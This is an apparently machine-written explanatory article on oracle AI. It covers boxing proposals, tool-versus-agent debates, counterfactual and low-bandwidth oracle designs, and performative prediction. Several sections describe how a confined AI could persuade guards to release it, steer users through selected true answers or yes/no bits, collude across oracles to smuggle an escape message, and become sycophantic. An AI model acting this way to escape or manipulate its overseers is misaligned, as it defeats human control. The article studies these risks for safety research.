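# Oracle AI: systems built to answer questions or judge truth, and their risks

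## What an oracle AI is and why people want one

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This is the usual definition, and it comes from *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012). Such a system sends no emails, moves no money and runs no machinery. Its answers change things only when a person reads them and acts on them. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, which hosted much of the early debate, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name.

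The idea of an oracle AI began as a safety measure. Its proponents feared that a superintelligence, a machine far better than people at almost every intellectual task, would shape the future according to goals its builders had got wrong. A machine that only answers questions leaves each decision with a person, who can doubt the answer, ask again or do nothing. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted superintelligence, though still dangerous.

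The word has since acquired a looser use, for chatbots that many people consult as an authority on facts, politics or their own lives. Nobody has confined these systems. What makes them oracles is the standing that people give their answers. (Computability theory has an unrelated "oracle", a hypothetical device that solves a given problem in a single step.)

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

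Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with other types of advanced AI, a comparison Katja Grace summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-term. If a city wanted less traffic, an oracle would answer which junctions to rebuild. A genie told to cut journey times by a tenth would reprogram the traffic lights and then wait for another command. A sovereign would run the roads indefinitely, setting tolls and closing streets as conditions changed.

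The types differ less in power than this suggests, because each can more or less stand in for the others. An oracle can give step-by-step instructions, and people who follow them exactly have something close to a genie. An oracle is easier to control, because its operators can seal it off and inspect any blueprint it produces before anyone builds from it. Even so, Bostrom did not think it was obvious how the types rank on safety, partly because so much depends on whoever operates an oracle.

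Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 for a further type, the tool, in a piece Grace quotes at length in *Superintelligence 16*. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the traveller can reject. In Karnofsky's scheme, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool displays A with its likely consequences and the alternatives. The tool is not instructed to get the user to accept A, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from it. Karnofsky contrasted this with the oracles then under discussion, which were either hostile intelligences in a box or agents with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully.

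Other writers define these categories differently. Steven Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, treats a tool AI as an oracle that does not improve itself. *Oracle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as a type of genie. They agree that an oracle is restricted to answering questions but disagree about how it works internally.

That disagreement matters because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected to the assumption that a system which only answers questions needs no goals. He argued that correct answers are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so a system that reliably finds them must direct its own search by deciding what to learn, what to compute, and how to improve. More computing power would help with all of that, so a capable enough oracle might have reason to acquire some, regardless of the harm to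 people.

Much of an oracle's risk depends on what its search selects for. Grace imagines a machine that looks for a plan that would produce many paperclips if a person carried it out. A different machine might look for words that would lead to many paperclips once a person heard them. The first machine scores a repellent plan as high as an attractive one that would produce as many paperclips, so being persuasive doesn't raise a plan's score. The second selects words for their effect on the listener, so it is built to manipulate. The first machine is still hazardous, because the person may not notice the plan's other effects. Yudkowsky's objection defeats the claim that an oracle is safe simply because it only answers questions, but it doesn't show that builders can't choose a safer target for the search.

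Commercial pressure, however, favors systems that act. People are slow, as Grace notes, and a business that has to wait for someone to read each answer will be tempted to let the machine act. Developers can already turn a model into an agent by adding "scaffolding", software that lets it plan ahead and interact with the world, so one model can serve as an oracle in one product and an agent in another. Some researchers still want a system that only answers questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a non-agentic question-answerer as an alternative to the industry's present course.

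### Chatbots as public oracles

Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, use "oracle" for a chatbot that people treat as an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text, and today's chatbots run on LLMs. People treat chatbots in much the same way when they ask questions of fact, so the word fits there too.

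The comparison is with the oracle at Delphi, which ancient Greeks travelled great distances to consult. Its answers were ambiguous, and Cheng and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, think this was useful because the asker had to frame the question, interpret the reply and notice their own reaction to it. Someone who feels disappointed by a coin toss may similarly learn which side they were hoping for. A chatbot, by contrast, is available at any hour and gives specific, confident answers. It is also prone to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so it may repeat people's existing leanings back to them with added authority.

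Cheng and colleagues also worry about scale. If very many people defer to the same few systems, the companies that provide them gain disproportionate influence over people's values and judgements. None of this requires a superintelligence, and confinement would not help, since the influence comes through the answers.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A provider has more power to shape what people hear when more of the steps behind an answer involve somebody's decision, and most of them do. For example, a user might ask whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, which economists disagree about.

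The process starts with collecting text, long before anyone asks a question. Developers and data workers gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They filter out duplicates and harmful material and adjust the balance of topics and sources. So people decide how much of the model's training text about wages comes from economics journals, newspapers or web forums. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cites evidence that how training data is curated greatly affects what a system can do and how it tends to behave.

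The next step is pre-training. The model is a network with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. It receives a stretch of text and predicts what follows, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After weeks or months of this on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, developers have a "base model" that can continue almost any text. Developers choose the objective, which favours likely text over true text. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give the example of GPT-3, an early language model that would repeat the common belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

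Post-training turns the base model into something that answers questions. Developers train it further on selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more probable. Someone picks the raters and writes their guidelines. For a question about the minimum wage, a guideline might favour a firm verdict or a survey of the rival findings. Raters can reward only what seems good to them, and a flattering or plausible mistake may seem very good. This is one way models become sycophantic.

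The company then builds a product around the model. The operator, who may be the developer or a business that pays to use the model, writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the question and that the user usually doesn't see. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a "chain of command" in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), under which its models are to follow the company's published rules and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. Adding a line that tells the model to distrust academic economists could change its answer to the wage question for every user.

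Many chatbots also use retrieval, meaning the system searches for pages and the model writes its answer from the results. Engineers choose the search method and decide which sources rank highly. The people who write the pages also choose what to say, and some may write with the chatbot in mind.

The model writes its reply only at this stage, one fragment at a time, choosing each from the probable continuations. Some systems write out intermediate reasoning first, and the operator may have added a filter that blocks certain outputs. The wording of the user's question also affects the result.

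Evans and colleagues trace an AI system's falsehoods to three causes: developers who build systems that do not robustly aim at truth, "principals" who instruct a system to be less than truthful, and outside sources that mislead it. They would hold developers or principals responsible for negligent falsehoods and would generally excuse falsehoods that come from bad sources. That excuse is weaker for retrieval systems, because the developer chose which sources the system would rely on.

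### Truthful and honest answers

An answer can match the world, or it can match what the system represents as true, and these come apart. Evans and colleagues define three properties, each of which must hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful. A system that never states anything is also truthful, so developers have to ask for useful answers as well. A model whose training text predates an election may name the previous president when a user asks who holds office, which is honest but false. A model that internally represents a product as faulty but praises it because the operator's instructions require it is dishonest, even if the product turns out to be fine.

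Honesty is difficult to define in practice because it depends on what a system believes, though it might seem fairer to demand than truth, since no system knows everything. Researchers can sometimes determine what a model assesses to be true by examining its internal workings. Where they cannot, honesty is "operationally undefined", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Requiring honesty alone also leaves a loophole, according to Evans and colleagues. If training rewards a false statement and also punishes dishonesty, a system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood.

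They therefore prefer a standard of truthfulness that bans "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. An inspector can apply this test without looking inside the model to find out what it believes, but someone must have the authority to judge which statements are likely to be false.

Neither property prevents a system from misleading people with true statements. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, discuss a case in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She replies, accurately, that he has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that honesty is about trust: an honest act gives the other person objective reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in their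 shared activity. Mary's reply is dishonest on this account, but they think the account applies only to systems that it is apt to treat as persons, so it may not apply to chatbots. Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to avoid misleading truths, but find the demand too vague to enforce as a first standard. They suggest that users ask a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would judge the earlier statement misleading, though this helps only if the system answers truthfully.

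### Checkable and uncheckable questions

The character of the answerer hardly matters for some questions, because the answers are easy to check. The prime factors of 10,057 are 89 and 113, which anyone can confirm by multiplying, though finding them takes more work. Many mathematical proofs are also easier to check than to find. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can spare readers from having to trust whoever wrote it. Forecasts can be checked only after the event, which may be too late for the person who relied on one.

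Other answers take a lot of work to check, or the asker can't check them at all. Evans and colleagues imagine a hunter-gatherer trying to evaluate the statement that birds evolved from dinosaurs. People may one day be in the same position when they try to evaluate what an advanced AI tells them. Some questions have no agreed answer to check against. Cheng and colleagues observe that whether to leave a relationship, for example, depends on the person's own values and changing circumstances.

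Developers also train models differently depending on whether answers can be checked. For mathematics and code, they can use "verifiable rewards", which depend on whether an answer is correct. For advice or contested politics, they rely much more on human raters' approval, so the risk of sycophancy is greatest where users are least able to catch it. Limiting an oracle to checkable questions would not give people everything they wanted from one. Arbital's contributors thought it might be possible to build a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, but they could not see how to use it "to save the world".

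### Trust, neutrality and control

Any oracle AI, whether proposed or already in use, raises the questions of whether people can trust its answers, whether those answers can be neutral, and who gains by controlling them. Trust depends on whether anyone can check the answers and, if no one can, on what the system's training rewarded. Neutrality is harder to define because it can mean accuracy, equal treatment of rival positions, or having no stake in the outcome, and an accurate answer can still disappoint one side of a dispute. Bostrom warned that people might misuse even an oracle that works as intended. Evans and colleagues feared that political interests would capture whatever institution decides what counts as true for AI systems and use it for propaganda or censorship.

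## The 2012 proposal for a confined question-answering superintelligence

Researchers had hoped to find goals that a superintelligence could safely pursue without restriction. *Thinking inside the box*, published in *Minds and Machines* in June 2012, called this "considerably harder than expected". Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom turned to oracles because a machine that only answered questions seemed to require less of its builders.

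Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), argues that a safe oracle should be many orders of magnitude easier to build than a safe AI that acts freely in the world. Suppose that libertarians, communists, environmentalists and several religious groups each build a free agent. Each group must give the machine most of its own values, and these differ between groups. If each group built an oracle instead, they would all want a machine that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong compares the two tasks roughly by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The free agent is harder to build because human values take a long program to describe.

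This compares the lengths of two specifications, but a short specification can still be very hard to meet. Later in the same paper, Armstrong concedes that writing a safe goal for an oracle is "not much simpler" than writing one for a free agent. The case for the oracle therefore depends mostly on the extra protection that confinement allows.

### The box and its safeguards

The proposed machine is a computer in a sealed space, without limbs or manufacturing equipment, that exchanges only text messages with the people outside. Armstrong suggests a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, in a concrete bunker, with explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. He prefers crude barriers because a superintelligence might hack an electronic lock with a blinking light but could not break down a wall. Engineers understand such barriers well, but no physical barrier can stop the machine from persuading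 people to release it. It could promise its keepers an end to poverty, or give them a useful invention with a hidden flaw. Society might also come to depend on it so heavily that nobody would dare switch it off. In informal role-playing games, people playing a confined AI have sometimes persuaded their guard to release them.

The operators could restrict the conversation itself. If the machine can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", persuasion takes much longer, though one-word answers can still steer people. Resetting the machine after each question prevents some long-term plans, but a single answer can still do harm. Limiting the information the machine receives is of limited use because a superintelligence could infer a great deal from the wording of a question, and the people asking could not tell how much they had revealed.

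Armstrong also suggests that operators ask only questions people could solve themselves, given enough time, and then check a random sample of the machine's answers. He thinks a thousand tests would give a good estimate of its trustworthiness, however many questions people ask. This is true of its average behaviour, since if a thousand random answers are all correct, the overall rate of false ones is probably below 0.3%. But if the machine gives a million answers and a single disastrous one is false, a sample of a thousand has only a 0.1% chance of including it. The method also rules out questions that only a superintelligence could answer, which are a large part of the reason for building one.

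Another check is to ask several oracles the same question when they cannot communicate. A false answer then goes undetected only if they all give it, which is unlikely if the oracles differ enough. Armstrong has less faith in testing an oracle's obedience by leaving forbidden resources within its reach, since a superintelligence would recognise the trap.

Armstrong expected the largest gains from work on the machine's motivation, but every method he considered had a serious flaw. Programmers who write explicit rules must define "stay in the box" so that it covers every copy of the program, and so that it allows waste heat to escape but forbids building a laser. If the machine discovers a new theory of physics in which electrons do not exist, rules that mention electrons may no longer make sense in its terms. Reinforcement learning avoids some of these problems by rewarding good behaviour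 instead of defining it. But nobody can be sure what the machine has learned, and it also learns which responses make people give rewards. Armstrong saw that as practice in manipulation, and the sycophancy of today's chatbots is a mild form of what he feared. He also mentioned making an oracle indifferent to the effects of its answers, which later designs try to do by changing its reward.

### Why an answer is also an action

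The box has to leave one route to the outside world open, because an oracle whose answers changed nothing would be useless. People ask questions whose answers will affect what they do, so each possible answer leads to a somewhat different future. A superintelligence could predict many of those futures. If it has a goal that depends on what happens outside the box, and it chooses its answers by how well they serve that goal, then it is choosing between futures, just as an agent with a body would. It could do this even while giving only true answers, by choosing which truths to mention.

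Giving the machine accuracy as its only goal does not solve this. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt et al., 2019) describes a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. The prediction makes investors lose confidence, and the company fails. Suppose the company has a 90% chance of surviving if the oracle predicts survival, but a 97% chance of failing if the oracle predicts failure, because that prediction would cause a panic. An oracle that maximises its chance of being right will predict failure, even though it has no goal of harming the company or escaping from its box.

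The LessWrong wiki entry concludes that an oracle with goals is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones, in which case its builders could have made a safe free agent instead. This is too strong, because some answers, such as the factors of a large number, give an oracle little room to steer the people who use them. The danger is greatest when the answer guides a large decision and nobody can verify it in time.

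### Whether yes and no are enough

In March 2020 a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong argued that even an oracle restricted to "yes" and "no" could carry out a plan of its own. Any finite plan can be written as a string of ones and zeros, and each answer supplies one digit. The oracle would answer correctly until people trusted it completely, then work the plan into its later answers. People would carry out the plan without seeing where it led.

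The argument fails as a proof. A string of answers spells out a plan only if people ask for the plan's digits in order ("Is the first digit a one?"), and, as readers objected, they have no reason to. The oracle controls only its answers, and these cannot influence what people ask next if they fix their questions in advance. Resetting the machine also makes a plan that spans many questions harder to sustain.

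A weaker version still holds, because an oracle can steer people without dictating a text to them. If a government put ten successive yes-or-no decisions to an oracle and always obeyed, the oracle would be choosing among 1,024 courses of action. The government would have thought of all of them, which limits the damage, but some could still be disastrous.

The best evidence on how much the choice of topic matters comes from ordinary chatbots. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version covertly argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third of that version's users. The researchers then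 added economic news and topic suggestions to every version, and the share rose to 60% by the end.

Eight weeks of this moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. A broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points. So users who choose their own topics are hard to steer towards a subject they rarely raise. This is less reassuring about an oracle, because people would ask it about the decisions that mattered to them. The chatbots in the experiment were also much weaker than the machine Armstrong had in mind.

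### The dispute over tool AI

A box is needed only if the machine inside has goals of its own. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the charity where Yudkowsky worked on AI risk, Karnofsky (2012) complained that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had simply assumed an "agent trapped in a box". He preferred a tool to an agent, and pointed out that nearly all existing software could run as a tool. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking one, in which case programmers could leave out the step of acting.

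Karnofsky answered the obvious objections. He argued that a tool that lacked data could recommend collecting more, and that one that helped to improve itself could stop after a set number of rounds. Some people would still build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe goals, so security measures were needed to stop them.

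Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) focused on how the tool would explain its plan. A chess program's full reason for a move is its search through a vast number of positions, which is too long for anyone to read. A more advanced system might propose a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. After accepting a dozen such answers without verification, the builders would probably require plans that people could understand. The program would then have to model its user and choose explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs.

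Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of what might follow. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

The program in this example goes wrong because it scores the patient's reaction. A tool that scored only treatments and reported them in a fixed format would not have that fault, but any format leaves things out. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagines an AI that considers how to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one of which is to kill everyone. A summary of that plan might omit the drawback or present it attractively, so a person who approves plans is protected only to the extent that the summary is complete. I can think of nothing in Karnofsky's scheme that guarantees a complete summary.

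### Why advisers became agents

Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally gives advice rather than acting. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen extends this argument and predicts that competition will push developers from tools to agents.

Part of the argument is that human review limits speed. If review takes a fraction h of the time needed for a decision, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. When review takes half the time, even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the pace, and a competitor who removes the reviewer doesn't have this limit. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, players at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later they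 picked from the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. The Go-playing program AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough training the best agent should at least match the best tool. That may be right about performance, but it doesn't show that the agent is as safe, or that a good tool would be too weak to be worth having.

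The commercial forecast has held up well. In late 2026 the leading products are general models that work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers had planned for this. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes OpenAI's five-stage scheme, in which the third stage is systems that act for a user over several days and the fifth is systems that can function as whole organisations. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) had instead predicted, in Branwen's summary, that narrow tools would win commercially despite the advantages of agency.

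The forecast about intelligence is harder to judge. Language models first became broadly capable by learning to predict text, without acting in the world, so Karnofsky was right that a powerful adviser could come first. But the difference between adviser and agent proved small. Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after training only on prediction, and developers have since used scaffolding to turn such models into agents. A developer can still keep a capable model as an oracle, but it must either choose to give up the revenue from agents or be required to by law.

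### Misuse by the owner

Armstrong acknowledged that an oracle's owners might use it for selfish or destructive ends, and that some answers are dangerous in themselves. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Branwen quotes, Bostrom went further, warning that an oracle could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that using it could also be extremely dangerous for the operator. Much would depend on who chose the questions and their order, and who heard the answers.

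The box does not protect against misuse by the people who run the oracle, because it restricts only the machine. Limiting the oracle to yes-or-no answers does not prevent misuse either. The oracle cannot make people ask for a plan one bit at a time, but an operator who wants a harmful program can choose to request it that way. A 1,000-byte program would take 8,000 questions, which a simple script could ask.

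Bostrom considered an oracle that would refuse any question if it predicted that answering would be catastrophic. The machine would have to predict what people would do with each answer and judge the result, the same ability that makes a goal-driven oracle dangerous. Someone would also have to define "catastrophic". Armstrong's libertarians and communists might agree on what counts as an accurate answer, but would be much less likely to agree on that definition or on who should own the machine.

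## Two designs that remove the incentive to manipulate

No box can stop an oracle from steering people through its answers, so in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed a perfect box and changed the oracle's reward and the range of answers it can give. They considered a worst-case oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent and picks whichever output earns the most reward. They also assumed that at least one possible output would trick or persuade someone into releasing the oracle, and that release would earn it more reward than any honest answer. Under these assumptions, the oracle would choose an output that gets it released.

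They proposed two designs that avoid this outcome and still give the oracle a reason to answer well. The counterfactual oracle earns nothing from any answer that people read. The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its operators consider safe.

### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual design hides a few answers at random and rewards the oracle only for those.

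Suppose the operators want to know F, a company's share price in three months. The oracle outputs a number, o. A random device then triggers an "erasure", E, with a small fixed probability.

- Without an erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read o.
- With an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores it, waits three months, compares it with the actual price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

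If I_E equals 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o).

Here S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its true expectation of F, provided the report does not affect F. The simplest example is the squared penalty, −(F − o)². If a share is equally likely to end at 10 or 20, a forecast of 15 is off by 5 either way, for a penalty of 25. A forecast of 10 is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half, for an average penalty of 50. More generally, any strictly convex, differentiable function g gives a proper scoring rule, S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared penalty plus F², and the extra term does not change which forecast is best as long as the oracle cannot influence F.

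The best answer follows in three steps, writing 𝔼 for an expected value:

1. Only erasures earn anything, so the expected reward is P(E) × 𝔼[S(F, o) | E]. The random device fixes P(E), and the oracle cannot change it.
2. When an erasure happens, nobody sees o, so o cannot affect the share price. In symbols, 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E).
3. The proviso in the definition of a proper scoring rule therefore holds, and the oracle does best by setting o = 𝔼(F | E), the expected price if nobody reads the answer.

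In this design, a message that would persuade someone to open the box has no value to the oracle, because it works only if a person reads it, and in that case the reward is already zero. If an erasure happened, the oracle would also lose its score for having sent the message. This holds however rare erasures are, because their probability scales every answer's expected score by the same factor. The answers can also be long, and the oracle can take several questions at once if a single erasure covers them all.

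### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network (one hidden layer of 128 units) that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody hears the forecast, company i earns 26 − i. If the forecast is public, investors and customers react to it, and the company earns 60% of the forecast plus 70% of what it would otherwise have earned.

Company 20 would earn 6 if nothing were announced. If the oracle announces p, the company earns

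0.7 × 6 + 0.6p = 4.2 + 0.6p.

The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, which is what the company would earn if nobody heard the prediction. Once people hear it, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only prediction that would still be correct after being announced is 10.5, the solution to p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which is far above the 6 the company would have earned without an announcement.

The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. When a forecast was published, companies earned 30% more than it had predicted. The training had worked as intended, but the forecasts were wrong most of the time because most of them were published.

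### The costs of erasure

The operators can ask only questions that an automatic system can score. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment works. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if, after an erasure, somebody tries the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system. The operators can't ask it whether a war would be just, or what would have happened under a policy that no one adopted.

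Learning is also slow. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it takes about 50,000 questions to get 500 training examples, and each example is available only once the outcome is known.

After an erasure, the operators have no answer and will be tempted to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, and the example of company 20 shows why. Suppose the operators always publish a replacement forecast, q, when they lose the first. The first oracle's best answer then changes from 6 to 4.2 + 0.6q. If the replacement comes from an identical oracle that gives the same answer, q must equal 4.2 + 0.6q, so both oracles again give the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5.

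The ban is hard to enforce. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will see its own forecast, but expects people to see the other's. The two forecasts are stable only if they are self-fulfilling, even though both companies have followed the rules. Operators may also rephrase an important question until they get an answer they can read. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that the oracle would have to predict a world in which no oracle could exist. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to do that, and for some questions such a world would be too unlike ours to be informative.

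The scoring system must also be secure, because it is now the only thing that reads the rewarded answers. In *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion of the design, one critic complained that it relies on "winning a game of engineering cleverness" against a superintelligence. Wei Dai partly defended the design in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), arguing that a program that only measures the distance between two stored numbers is much harder to manipulate than a human reader. Random selection also prevents the oracle from behaving well in training and differently in use, because it answers before anyone knows whether the answer will count for training.

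Dai still thought it wrong or misleading to call the designs "both safe and useful". The mathematics shows which answer earns the most reward, but training may produce a network that pursues something else, such as reward on future questions as well as the current one. The oracle might also predict that a hostile group will seize the scoring system, and give answers that suit that group. Counterfactual oracles are not the only systems with these problems, but erasure does not solve them.

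### Erasures that happen only in the model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves the erasures from the real world into the oracle's reasoning. The oracle learns a model of how the world behaves from everything it observes. It then plans its answer in an edited copy of that model, where people see a blank screen whatever the oracle outputs. It picks the answer that best describes the future of the edited world and always shows that answer to its real users.

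The oracle has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, but it has never observed this. Holtman suggests that the operators could bring back a few real erasures as experiments, or that the oracle could learn from occasions when people asked about something else. An answer about the wheat harvest gives investors no information about a software company, so the company's share price that week is evidence of what happens without a forecast. The problem with second oracles remains, because people in the edited world might respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle.

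*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests making erasure part of the question, by asking a predictor how likely an event is on the assumption that the predictor's output is deleted at once. This needs no random device, but if the assumption contradicts the predictor's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid.

In all these versions, the oracle describes a world in which nobody reads its answer. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that this is the wrong world, because anyone who reads the answer knows that the assumption is false. How much that matters depends on the question. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks want a self-negating prophecy, one that prompts them to prevent what it predicts. A health ministry that asks how many people an epidemic will kill if nobody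 is warned can act on the answer and prevent some of those deaths. But an investor who wants to know what a company will earn after the forecast appears in the newspapers needs an answer that accounts for the effect of publication, and for company 20 the answer of 6 is too low.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers. It would still gain from being released, but it cannot ask for release because the operators restrict it to a list of permitted answers, which leaves out anything that might lead to an escape. They could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers. Safety depends mostly on that estimate, and nobody knows how to make it for a superintelligence.

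Armstrong and O'Rourke add a condition to the older idea of restricting an oracle to "yes" or "no" answers. The reward for each answer must depend on that question only, so that the oracle gains nothing by spreading a plan over many answers.

They illustrate the reward with a list of companies and the question of which share will do best next week. If r(o) is the rank that the chosen share achieves and |L| is the length of the list, the reward is

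R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

With five companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. But naming a share may itself raise the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", which means that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. They include a blank answer, ∅, in the list and require that

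argmax 𝔼(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax 𝔼(R(o′)),

where argmax picks out the answer o′ with the highest expected reward. The left side is the best answer in a world where the oracle stays silent, and the right side is the best answer in a world that hears it.

Suppose that, without a forecast, share A would rise by 5% and share B by 4%. If being named adds half a percentage point, B rises by only 4.5% when the oracle names it, so A remains the best answer and the condition holds. If being named adds three points, B rises by 7%, more than A's 5%. The oracle can earn the full reward by naming either share, and its answer decides which one rises more. To tell these cases apart, the operators need to know roughly how strongly people will react, which is easier to estimate for a minor forecaster than for an oracle that everyone trusts.

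This design can be used for questions that no automatic system could score. The operators might ask which of several research projects to fund, then fund the oracle's choice along with another picked at random. They would reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, which they could judge entirely subjectively. But subjective judgement brings back an old problem, because a project that merely impresses the judges gets the oracle the same reward as one that succeeds.

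The limit on message length fails if operators combine oracles carelessly. For example, operators might trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 2⁵ = 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Together the oracles can send any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, but the operators have checked only the halves. If neither oracle has received its reward yet, both would gain from a ten-bit message that led to their release, so each has a reason to supply its part. To prevent this, the operators can verify the first oracle's answer, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. This works only when half an answer can be verified alone, which isn't possible for a drug's formula.

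### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because someone announced it. Economists studied such predictions long before anyone worried about oracle AI. Heitzig recounts that Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, showed in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Their proofs assume that the reaction doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes.

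*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the subject into machine learning. It calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts of traffic, crime and share prices can also change what drivers, police forces and traders do.

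Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals for such a forecaster. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best one for the world that results from announcing it. A forecast is performatively optimal if no other forecast would score better once each forecast's own effects are counted. The two differ in an example based on a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.1 × (p − 0.5), where p is the announced probability of heads. The stable forecast is about 72.2%, which matches the coin's actual probability once announced. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. A system that maximises its score would announce 75%, because the exaggeration makes the coin slightly easier to predict and lowers the average squared error from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

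A self-fulfilling forecast can emerge without anyone intending it. Suppose the forecaster for company 20 is trained on the results of published forecasts instead of erased ones. It announces 6, and the profit is 7.8. After retraining it announces 7.8, and the profit is 8.88. The next forecast is 8.88 and the profit is about 9.53, with later forecasts approaching 10.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable forecast if the reaction to forecasts is weak enough and the measure of error satisfies certain mathematical conditions. Here each extra point in the forecast adds 0.6 to the profit, so the steps shrink. If it added more than a full point, the steps would grow and the forecasts would not settle.

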